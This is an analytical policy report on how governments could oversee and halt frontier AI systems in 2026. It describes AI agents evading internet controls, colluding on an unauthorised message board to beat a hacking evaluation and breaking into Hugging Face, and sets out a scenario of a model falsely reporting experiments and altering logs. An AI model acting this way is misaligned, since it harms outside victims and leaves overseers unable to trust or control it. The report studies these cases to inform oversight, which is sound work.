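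Most of the criticism was about procedure. Jayapal worried about ad hoc enforcement. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly made policy through private letters to single companies instead of public rules for all companies. Ami Bera, another Democrat, praised Anthropic's cooperation but doubted that the government could compel the next company to come forward. The bureau wanted $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million, and Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies rather than fund the increase. Kessler expected more rules on the release of frontier models, but he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

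None of these exchanges concerned a model with goals of its own. That does not show members dismissed the possibility, because the hearing came before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, over six days in July. OpenAI had been testing how well several of its models could hack, with their safeguards reduced. Its models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model used only internally was mainly responsible.

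METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly, while earlier accounts had suggested one or two. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). They were trying to find out how to get past a common hacking evaluation.

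OpenAI concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. That conclusion is more credible because it counts against the company's own training methods. The failure resembles the case of the robot arm, which learned to look as if it was grasping an object. In both cases the system tried to succeed on a test in a way its developers did not want, but the agents could also break into other companies' computers. Their behaviour can be explained without supposing that they wanted power or meant to resist their operators. OpenAI had asked them to hack and had weakened their safeguards, so the incident is poor evidence of how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

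The early response is more informative for crisis planning. The behaviour first appeared in OpenAI's research environment in May. On 27 June a security tool alerted the company to suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided that they did not need to stop the evaluation, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). That decision probably seemed more reasonable at the time than it does in hindsight, because staff who run hacking tests expect models to do odd things. The first people to decide whether to stop these agents were therefore on-call staff rather than executives or officials. They would not have had to make that judgment if a rule had required them to isolate any agents communicating through an unauthorised channel.

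The alert also came one day after OpenAI began the limited release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Officials were checking who could use OpenAI's next product while agents inside the company were misbehaving in a test. Even a finished version of the June framework might not have helped, because OpenAI used the research model only internally. A framework for misalignment would have to cover systems from the time a company starts running them.

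### Anthropic's review

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic looked through the records of its own hacking tests. It found three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The break-ins happened between April and July, so some may have gone unnoticed for months.

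Anthropic's case is weaker evidence of misalignment than OpenAI's. The test environments were misconfigured, so a model might have mistaken a real company for part of the exercise and attacked it. The damage to the victim would be the same either way, but better isolation would fix a configuration problem, whereas a model that recognized it was leaving the exercise and continued would also need different training.

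The incidents led to a temporary halt in AI training and stricter security procedures, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). This entry in a public incident database is AI-generated, so it is a weak source for the details. If it is right, Anthropic slowed down for a time on its own initiative, as the leading state does in some of the formal models. A short halt sacrifices much less than giving up a race to superintelligence, so it is poor evidence of how long a company would hold back if a competitor were about to overtake it.

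The Commerce Department is not known to have restricted OpenAI's research model or Anthropic's tests as it had restricted Fable. Officials may take misuse more seriously than misalignment, but there are other explanations. The attacks were over by the time the companies disclosed the break-ins. No foreign customers were waiting for OpenAI's research model, so an order against access would have achieved little. OpenAI had also been working with the administration for some time, while officials had come to distrust Anthropic. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a case in which officials learned of a misaligned system while it was still running.

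### The accord and the demand for rules

At the end of September, President Trump hosted the heads of leading AI companies at the White House and announced that they had signed a voluntary accord. An Associated Press report carried by Fortune said the companies would effectively police themselves. Self-policing uses what the people closest to the systems know, and it can start without new legislation. But OpenAI's staff were already policing their own agents on 27 June. An accord would have improved their decision only if it had changed what they had to do after an alert or given someone else authority to overrule them.

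Some in the industry had asked for more than this. Anthropic called for "strong regulation" applied equally to all frontier developers when its models became available again. In its earlier statement, it had accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair, clear legal process based on technical facts. But it objected to the standard it thought officials had used in June. Anthropic argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow ones would essentially halt all new releases.

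A sceptic can answer that regulation would protect Anthropic. Clear rules would spare the company another surprise letter. If the law also required every developer to provide what Anthropic offered the government, including dedicated staff and a share of its computing power, smaller competitors would suffer most because they could least afford it. This is a good reason to examine the details of any rule a company proposes, but not to reject the rule, since a company can gain from a measure that also makes the public safer. A voluntary accord serves the companies' interests too, because it leaves them free to decide how much safety work to do.

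Officials who suspect that companies exaggerate danger to get favourable rules may discount a company's true warning in a crisis, especially if acting on it would also hold back that company's competitors.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force. He said in a social media post that it would coordinate federal work "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and would protect Americans' interests. He also named as members Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to the President and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

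The announcement is evidence that the administration puts American leadership first, even after a summer of break-ins. The evidence is limited, because presidents usually announce new bodies in terms of national success, and protecting Americans could include protecting them from a misaligned system. The choice of members may matter more. Michael also supervises the Pentagon's AI office. When the office took its new name, its head described its mission as "decisive military superiority across every domain", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Supervising that office gives Michael an obvious reason to argue against a pause. None of the four members named runs the Commerce center that tests frontier models, although the Force may have other members.

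A group with direct access to the President could be useful if a system had to be stopped quickly, but it could also leave fewer people able to challenge a mistake. Clayton's agencies would estimate how close China was, and he would lead the discussion of how to respond. If those estimates were wrong, the rest of the group might find it hard to say so.

On the day Commerce lifted its controls on Anthropic, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the abilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. At least one senior official, then, took the technology very seriously. But someone who thinks of AI as a nuclear weapon may worry mainly about who has it. They would naturally respond to a dangerous model by keeping it from adversaries and building a better one, and neither would help if the model did not obey its owner.

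Under a memorandum of 13 October, the Justice Department's new task force is to coordinate cases against foreign governments, criminal organisations, and individuals or companies that use AI for fraud or other unlawful conduct (Bracewell, *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). It is also the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force and will advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation".

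Prosecutors usually ask who meant to commit a crime. In the Hugging Face attack, there may have been no such person, because the agents broke in against their developer's wishes. The task force is also supposed to write guidance on how prosecutors should evaluate companies' compliance measures, which could explain what precautions a developer must take when testing a model that can hack. If the guidance made developers liable for every escape, they would have a strong reason to contain their models, but also a reason not to report an escape that nobody outside the company had noticed.

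## How close China is, and whether it is racing

Pausing would put the United States at less of a disadvantage if China were far behind, or if its leaders were not trying to build superintelligence first. Officials can estimate how far behind China is by testing the models that Chinese companies release. Whether China's leaders intend to race is harder to judge, and they may not have decided.

### The gap in months

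Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Mahmood (2026) gave that figure to a House committee in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*. By May, the Commerce Department had found that V4 Pro, a leading model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, was about eight months behind, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Two other 2026 estimates of the gap are shorter.

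| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | DeepSeek V4 Pro against the best American models | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models against American ones, average since 2023 | 7 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open models against closed ones | 4 months |

The figures differ partly because a developer can be close behind in hacking and further behind in other skills. The four-month figure also compares open models with closed ones, rather than one country with another. Some open models are American and some Chinese models are closed, so the figure is not evidence that China has nearly halved its lag since January.

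The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. Suppose a Chinese developer releases a model every six months, and each one matches what American models could do seven months earlier. The gap is seven months on the day of release and almost 13 just before the next release, although neither side has changed pace.

Tests of released models also miss the models that companies and governments don't release. For example, OpenAI was using the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack only internally. The real gap is larger than the published one if American companies hold back more than Chinese ones do, though a secret Chinese project would make it smaller.

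### What the lead would buy

If China's progress continued unchanged, a six-month American pause would cut the eight-month lead that the Commerce Department estimates to two months. If the lead were actually four months, the same pause would put the United States two months behind.

In cyber security, a lead gives American companies time to repair the weaknesses their own models find, before Chinese hackers have models that can find them too. The companies may not have enough time. In May, 32 members of the House warned the White House that repairs might not keep up with discoveries, Axios reported.

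The United States also has more of the best chips. China might build a model as good as the best American one but be unable to run as many copies, which would matter if those copies were doing research or defending networks. Export controls are supposed to preserve this advantage, but they have gaps. Washington licenses some sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Chinese companies can also rent computing power in other countries, though the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips on 16 November. Smuggling may be another gap, and allegations about it were adding to the tension between the two governments that month, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

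Tighter controls would probably do little during a short pause, because the chips already in China would keep running. They are more useful for lengthening the lead before a crisis than for protecting it during one.

Chinese developers can also narrow the gap through distillation, which means training their models on the answers of American ones. Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with over 13 million of the exchanges coming from one Chinese developer, MiniMax. Mahmood suggests that copying may explain why China stays a steady few months behind, because independent research would be unlikely to produce such a regular pattern. But two countries that improved at the same rate would also stay the same distance apart, and he concedes that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI. He works for the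 America First Policy Institute, which wants Washington to do more against China, and the companies that supplied the figures would benefit from limits on their competitors.

If Mahmood is right, his evidence also supports Karl Mueller's point that an American pause would slow a "fast follower" too. The American lead would then shrink by less than the length of the pause.

Theft could shorten the lead more abruptly. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets, including some about how Google ran its AI data centres. Engineers need time to apply such secrets, but they could use stolen model weights immediately if they had enough chips. Mahmood repeats a claim that foreign states regularly steal the weights of leading models, but the evidence he cites is only insiders' beliefs.

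A rival could also sabotage an American model. Researchers found in 2025 that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data could plant a hidden trigger in a model with 13 billion parameters. If a rival did this, officials might spend months investigating the model for misalignment while China kept developing its own.

### Wide adoption or superintelligence

China's published plans support the view that Beijing mainly wants AI to be widely used. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" policy, which called for AI agents and devices to pass 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The policy set no date for AGI. A government with these priorities would care more about having cheap, reliable models than about having the most capable one a few months sooner.

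Chinese companies have also published the weights of many of their strongest models. A government that expected those models to give it a decisive weapon would be unlikely to let its rival download them. Rendall and colleagues add that the competition does not yet involve the level of secrecy and technology controls seen in the nuclear arms race.

Those who believe China is racing can point to a 2017 State Council plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. They can also point to companies such as Alibaba, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI in September 2025 as a starting point and superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Alibaba had already promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in AI and cloud computing over three years.

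Wu's speech is better evidence about Alibaba than about the Chinese government. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it gains when customers expect AI to become much more powerful. But American companies set similar goals before Washington took much interest in them, and Beijing could take over a promising private project quickly. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a discussion covered in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, a Chinese breakthrough or an American scare might be enough to change the policy.

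China's military use of AI is not enough to show that it is racing to build superintelligence. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. They could do that with systems far short of superintelligence. It would be stronger evidence of a race if Beijing pooled several companies' scarce chips in one project, or if leading developers suddenly stopped publishing model weights and their researchers stopped publishing papers.

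Chinese officials treat loss of control as a danger. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, includes preventing loss of control among its principles, though the framework is guidance, not law. At the White House a year later, President Xi Jinping said both countries should "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control," according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He repeated the point in November.

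These statements are some evidence that Beijing would listen to a warning about a misaligned system, but weaker evidence that it would stop a system of its own. The Communist Party also has political reasons for wanting AI under control, since a model can produce material that the party's censors forbid, but a developer could satisfy the censors without solving the alignment problem.

### How the choice looks from Beijing

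A Chinese official judging American intentions faces the same difficulty. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that after meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November, President Trump announced "joint guardrails" but also said that "whoever wins SI wins". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks for the United States, said the country "must stay ahead". He also blamed AI attacks on Chinese models, four months after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

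In May, Bessent said that agreeing on a safety protocol with China was possible only because the United States was ahead. He may have meant to reassure Americans who feared giving something away. To officials in Beijing, the remark suggests that Washington might stop talking if China caught up, and that American officials would regard Chinese restraint as a way to keep their lead.

Export controls support the same reading. The Commerce Department issued its rules on remote access three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Earlier that month, an editorial in the state-run China Daily accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports. American officials could answer that a longer lead would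 let them slow down more safely. But nothing in the controls commits the United States to slow down, so a Chinese official has no reason to count on it. The licensed H200 sales are evidence against that reading, since a government determined to win above all else would probably not allow them.

In the RAND model's coordination game, it makes sense for a country to hold back only if it is confident that its rival will too. American officials said little in 2026 that would give Beijing that confidence. Restraint is even harder for a country that is behind, which is why only the leader pauses in the world that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion.

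Suppose Washington announced that it had stopped its best system because of signs of misalignment. A Chinese official might suspect a trick, or see a chance to overtake the United States. But if China is four to eight months behind, its own developers could soon have a system of similar ability, perhaps with the same fault. Beijing would have a selfish reason to want the American evidence, and Washington would have reason to share enough of it to be believed.

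### The dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the governments announced that the talks would continue and that they would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

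The US and Chinese governments described the dialogue similarly except for its name. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that the leaders had agreed to use SI instead of AI. China announced a dialogue on "artificial intelligence" (Xinhua's *Urgent*, 2026). According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's Foreign Ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", which falls short of agreeing to use it.

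The governments disagree more seriously about what the talks should lead to. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that a Chinese spokesman called them an "important pathway" for global governance and wanted the United Nations to have a central role. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation".

For the November round, Bessent expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. People close to China's negotiators hoped to discuss which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天. They also wanted to settle which incidents each government must report, how quickly, and what should happen if it fails to.

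This is unusually direct evidence that some people on the Chinese side take escaped models seriously. A strict reporting rule would also serve China's interests. The break-ins that companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 involved American models, so Washington would have had to explain most of them under such a rule.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the meeting mentioned this agreement, and the Chinese account included no limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted. Xi and President Biden had agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding would be broader if both sides accept Bessent's version, but it would not apply to a misaligned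 system in a company's laboratory.

Officials planned to hold the next AI dialogue on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, but neither government appears to have published an account of the outcome. The talks are also part of the two countries' trade negotiations, so a tariff dispute could interrupt the discussion of escaped AI. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 unless they extend it again.

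The incident channel still needs rules and staff. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on when to notify each other. More than three weeks passed between OpenAI's first alert and its disclosure of the break-out. During that time, a channel to Beijing would have been little use unless the company had told Washington.

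Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, expects the channel to cover incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. By the time a dangerous system causes that much harm, its operators may already have lost control of it. A joint pause would do the most good while the system is still contained, but a disputed test result at that stage would fall below the threshold. American officials would have to decide whether to tell Beijing anyway, knowing that the warning might reveal how far ahead the United States was.

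## Proposals for government oversight of AI developers

American officials could warn Beijing about a dangerous system only if they knew about it, and at present they mostly know what companies choose to tell them. The voluntary White House accord does little to change this. Legislators, researchers and one of the companies have proposed stricter schemes, which differ in who sees the evidence of a problem, who judges it, who can order a halt and what happens if the developer refuses.

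| Scheme, with its status in early December 2026 | Who sees the evidence | Who judges it | Who can order a halt | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law, with reporting from January 2027) | A private auditor; state officials receive reports | The auditor, against the developer's own safety plan | Nobody | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act (law, enforceable on general-purpose models since August 2026) | The European Commission, on request | The Commission | The Commission, for the EU market only | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
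| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | A licensed private evaluator and the Commerce Department | The evaluator, then the Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary of Commerce | Fines of up to $10 million a day, and prison for wilful violations |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House bill) | The Department of Homeland Security, after an incident | The same department | The same department | Fines of up to $20 million a day |
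| Anthropic's draft bill (not introduced) | A registered outside evaluator and the Commerce Department | The evaluator, the department and a judge | A federal judge, at the department's request | The court enforces its order |
| Centralised government project (proposal) | Project staff, auditors, a Board and the President | The Board | Any technical employee at first, then the Board or the President | There is no separate developer, but leaders might ignore the Board |

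### State and European laws

Illinois enacted SB 315 in the summer of 2026, after California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The Illinois law takes most of its definitions and thresholds from those two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must publish a safety plan, report critical safety incidents and give employees a way to raise concerns. They must also send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, as Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) explains.

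Illinois requires a developer to report an incident to the state's emergency agency and attorney general within 72 hours, the same period as in New York, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell law enforcement or a public safety authority within 24 hours. An emergency agency knows how to respond to a flood or a chemical spill, but it would need outside help to judge whether a model was hiding its goals.

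Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring an annual independent audit from 1 January 2028. The duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. But Carahsoft, a government technology supplier, describes the audit as a check on whether the developer has followed its own safety plan, so a developer whose plan promised little could pass easily.

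The state laws also have a gap in their coverage of misaligned systems. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, concluded that neither the California law nor the New York law would have required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Under California's law, for instance, loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Illinois's law probably has a similar gap because its definitions are so close to those in the other two laws.

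Two other California bills concern AI certifiers and auditors. As first drafted in 2025, SB 813 would have had the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits. The defence would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but it would also protect a developer whose model the certifiers had wrongly passed. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, with rules on their independence.

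The European Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, examine the model, and order the provider to restrict or withdraw it. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and are stronger than any American state's. But they mainly cover models on the European market, and may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. An American company could obey a withdrawal order by leaving Europe and still run the model in the United States.

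### Bills in Congress

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that US House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. The most detailed proposal for stopping a dangerous model is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July. Erin Houchin, who supports the bill, said that week's news of a model breaking out of its developer's test environment was "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

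The bill's strictest rules would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to hire a private evaluator licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The evaluator could see unredacted records and question staff, and would report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. Unlike the Illinois auditor, it would judge whether the company's safety plan was good enough. Its work would also cover models that the company used only internally.

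The evaluator judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill does not specify whether staying ahead of China counts as a benefit. If it does, an evaluator could approve a riskier model because a rival was close behind, and competition would influence what is supposed to be a technical judgement.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes a proposal to let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order would also cover versions that the developer made by modifying the model, so the developer could not escape it by quickly retraining the model. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding, and it would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a full written finding and would last 90 days, and the Secretary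 could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

Lawyers would probably argue about the word "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. The government could claim that a foreseeable risk of a model escaping control is already present, even if the escape might be months away. The company would reply that this makes "imminent" meaningless. The order would take effect as soon as the company received it, so the model would normally stay off while they argued.

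These emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent some improvised measures like the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June. But if the Secretary of Commerce thought a halt would help China too much, no other department could order one on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

The bill is likely to change. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take over in January, and Trahan is rewriting the bill, possibly without Obernolte (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Her version would add audits and disclosure rules for AI systems that help to build their successors. It would also let states keep stricter laws, whereas the original would override much of the AI legislation in California, New York and Illinois. Broadband Breakfast's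 *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November. Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets will have to be reintroduced, and Democrats alone will not have enough seats to override a presidential veto.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Ted Lieu, its Democratic sponsor, wants Congress to pass it before January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill would cover only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not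 released, so the bill might not have covered it.

Anthropic has given members of Congress its own draft AI safety bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says that under the draft only the Commerce Department could seek to stop a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington. Requiring a judge's approval first would protect against a hasty or vindictive order better than a hearing held afterwards. But the model might keep running until the judge ruled, and the judge would have to assess a disputed alignment test with little time or training.

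The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the largest models to join a testing programme run by government scientists at the Department of Energy before deploying them. Developers that did not join would risk fines of at least $1 million a day. The department could ask for a model's code, training data and weights. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, of July 2026, would also set up tests before deployment but make incident reporting voluntary, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Like the June executive order, both bills tie testing to deployment, so they could miss a system used only internally.

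The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without permission and keep running despite attempts to shut it down, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). OpenAI's agents had already shown in July that they could get into secured systems without permission. If a system had to meet only some of these criteria, the ban could apply to models well short of superintelligence in the usual sense.

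### Evaluators inside the companies

Officials would learn about problems sooner if their own experts worked inside the companies. IFP recommends that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, place staff with frontier developers to follow the companies' main research projects, internal use of models and attitude to risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting outside evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

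An embedded evaluator might have learned of OpenAI's security alert in June, before the attack on Hugging Face. Whether that would have helped depends on the evaluator's authority. An evaluator who was there at the company's invitation could urge staff to stop the test and perhaps call officials in Washington, but could not order anything. The company could also ask a troublesome evaluator to leave, unless a law or contract prevented it. Evaluators who work beside the same engineers for years may also come to share their assumptions. Regular rotation would reduce that problem, though each new evaluator would need time to learn how the company works.

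CAISI would need far more staff to do this. IFP wants Congress to give it at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its reported budget, and has previously recommended a staff of 184. That funding would be about $457,000 per employee, which would have to cover salaries, computing and outside contracts. A House draft from June 2026 would have authorised $100 million a year for three years and higher pay for technical experts, according to ArcaMax, but would also have ended the centre's authority after three years.

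The money is part of IFP's larger plan for automated AI research, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of improving AI. More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the government to help develop ways to "pace" this work. IFP found good evidence that automation is increasing, but less evidence about how much it will speed up progress or how dangerous that would be. It proposes that CAISI and the companies agree in advance on thresholds for unacceptable risk. If a system crossed one, companies would move researchers and computing power from automated research to safety work, stronger public defences or wider use of existing models.

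Moving computing from research to customers offers officials an option between a full halt and carrying on as before. A company that moved half of its research computing this way would still earn money from that computing, so it would have less reason to resist. But IFP does not recommend that anyone commit to the guidelines now. Crossing a threshold would only lead officials and companies to consider moving resources, and a company that refused would not automatically face a penalty.

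### Safety cases and a government project

In most of these schemes, a developer has to stop only after someone shows that its model is dangerous. Under a safety case requirement, the developer must instead make a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use before it can go ahead. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already asks something similar of reactor designers, who must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

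*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) includes safety cases in a plan for a single AGI project under government control, but takes no position on whether the government should create one. Technical teams would have to present a safety case before training a model, after the first stage of training, before using the model internally, and before giving it access to more data or systems. A Board of technical experts would vote on each step, and approval would require more than a simple majority.

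Nobody can yet make a complete safety case for a model much more advanced than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts this and concludes that pauses would probably be necessary. An advocate of racing would say this amounts to a moratorium, but officials would at least know from the start that the project might have to wait for safety research, and that nobody can predict how long the research will take.

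The project would have seven safety features:

- rules for passing warnings to leaders quickly
- emergency pauses
- the Board
- an internal audit team, and a separate team to estimate risk
- a division to track rivals and prepare for diplomacy
- research on how to verify an international agreement
- limits on how far AI systems could automate the project's research.

Congress would give the AGI project's Board legal powers. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests modelling appointments on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has at most five members, with no more than three from the same party, and whose members need Senate confirmation. That board can only make recommendations, whereas the AGI project's Board could forbid a training run. This would make it stronger than the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*, where the company's own leaders have votes.

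It is unclear how the government would take over the AI industry. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests using the Defense Production Act but acknowledges that experts dispute whether this would work without Congress or the courts. The government has no nationalised AI project, and Congress has not passed the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which would have the Energy Department plan for superintelligence, with nationalisation as one option.

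The armed forces have a much smaller scheme. The defence authorisation act for 2026 required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must study how AGI might develop, what rivals are doing and how the department should adopt and control such systems, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. It could prepare the department's position for a crisis, but it has no authority to inspect or stop a private company's model.

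### One finding under two schemes

Suppose an evaluator is reading the records of an unreleased model that a large American company uses for its own research. She notices that the model reported several safety experiments as complete without running them, then altered the log that would have shown this.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the company does not have to report the deception as a critical safety incident if the records came from a test designed to elicit it. If the model deceived during ordinary work, the company must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. This applies only if the deception was aimed at the company's controls or monitoring and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The company could argue that a few false experiment reports do not show such an increase.

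Wherever the records came from, the evaluator's organisation must itself notify the company and the department within seven days if it decides that an earlier finding of adequate safety no longer holds, and must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it decides that the risk is imminent.

In Hastings-Woodhouse's project, the evaluator would be an employee who could have the training run stopped at once by contacting a designated senior colleague, whose only task would be to carry out the request. This colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, so it could not persuade him to refuse.

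The table assumes that the model is still in training and that everyone recognises the problem immediately.

| Time since discovery | FRONTIER Act | Government project |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | No deadline yet | The designated colleague stops the training run |
| 1 hour | No deadline yet | The compliance and risk teams receive a written justification |
| Several hours | No deadline yet | If the threat is credible, the Board and a senior executive branch official take over |
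| 3 days | The company must have reported an incident, and the evaluator must have referred an imminent risk | Training stays paused unless the Board has accepted a safety case |
| 7 days | The evaluator must have reported that an earlier assessment no longer holds | As above |
| 28 days | The company's response to that report must have reached the Commerce Department | As above |

The 24-hour rule for imminent danger to life would shorten the first route, but that report goes to a law enforcement agency. The FBI might then hear about the model two days before the officials who could suspend it. The bill also allows only staff with a specific need to see incident reports. That protects trade secrets, but intelligence analysts who know how close China is might not learn of the problem unless the Commerce Department told them.

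The evaluator's two deadlines start only when her organisation reaches a conclusion, so if its experts spend three weeks deciding whether the altered log was deception or a software fault, neither deadline starts until they finish. The company has less room to delay, because its 72 hours start once the facts justify a reasonable belief, even if managers say they are still unsure. The table lists no deadline for the Secretary's decision.

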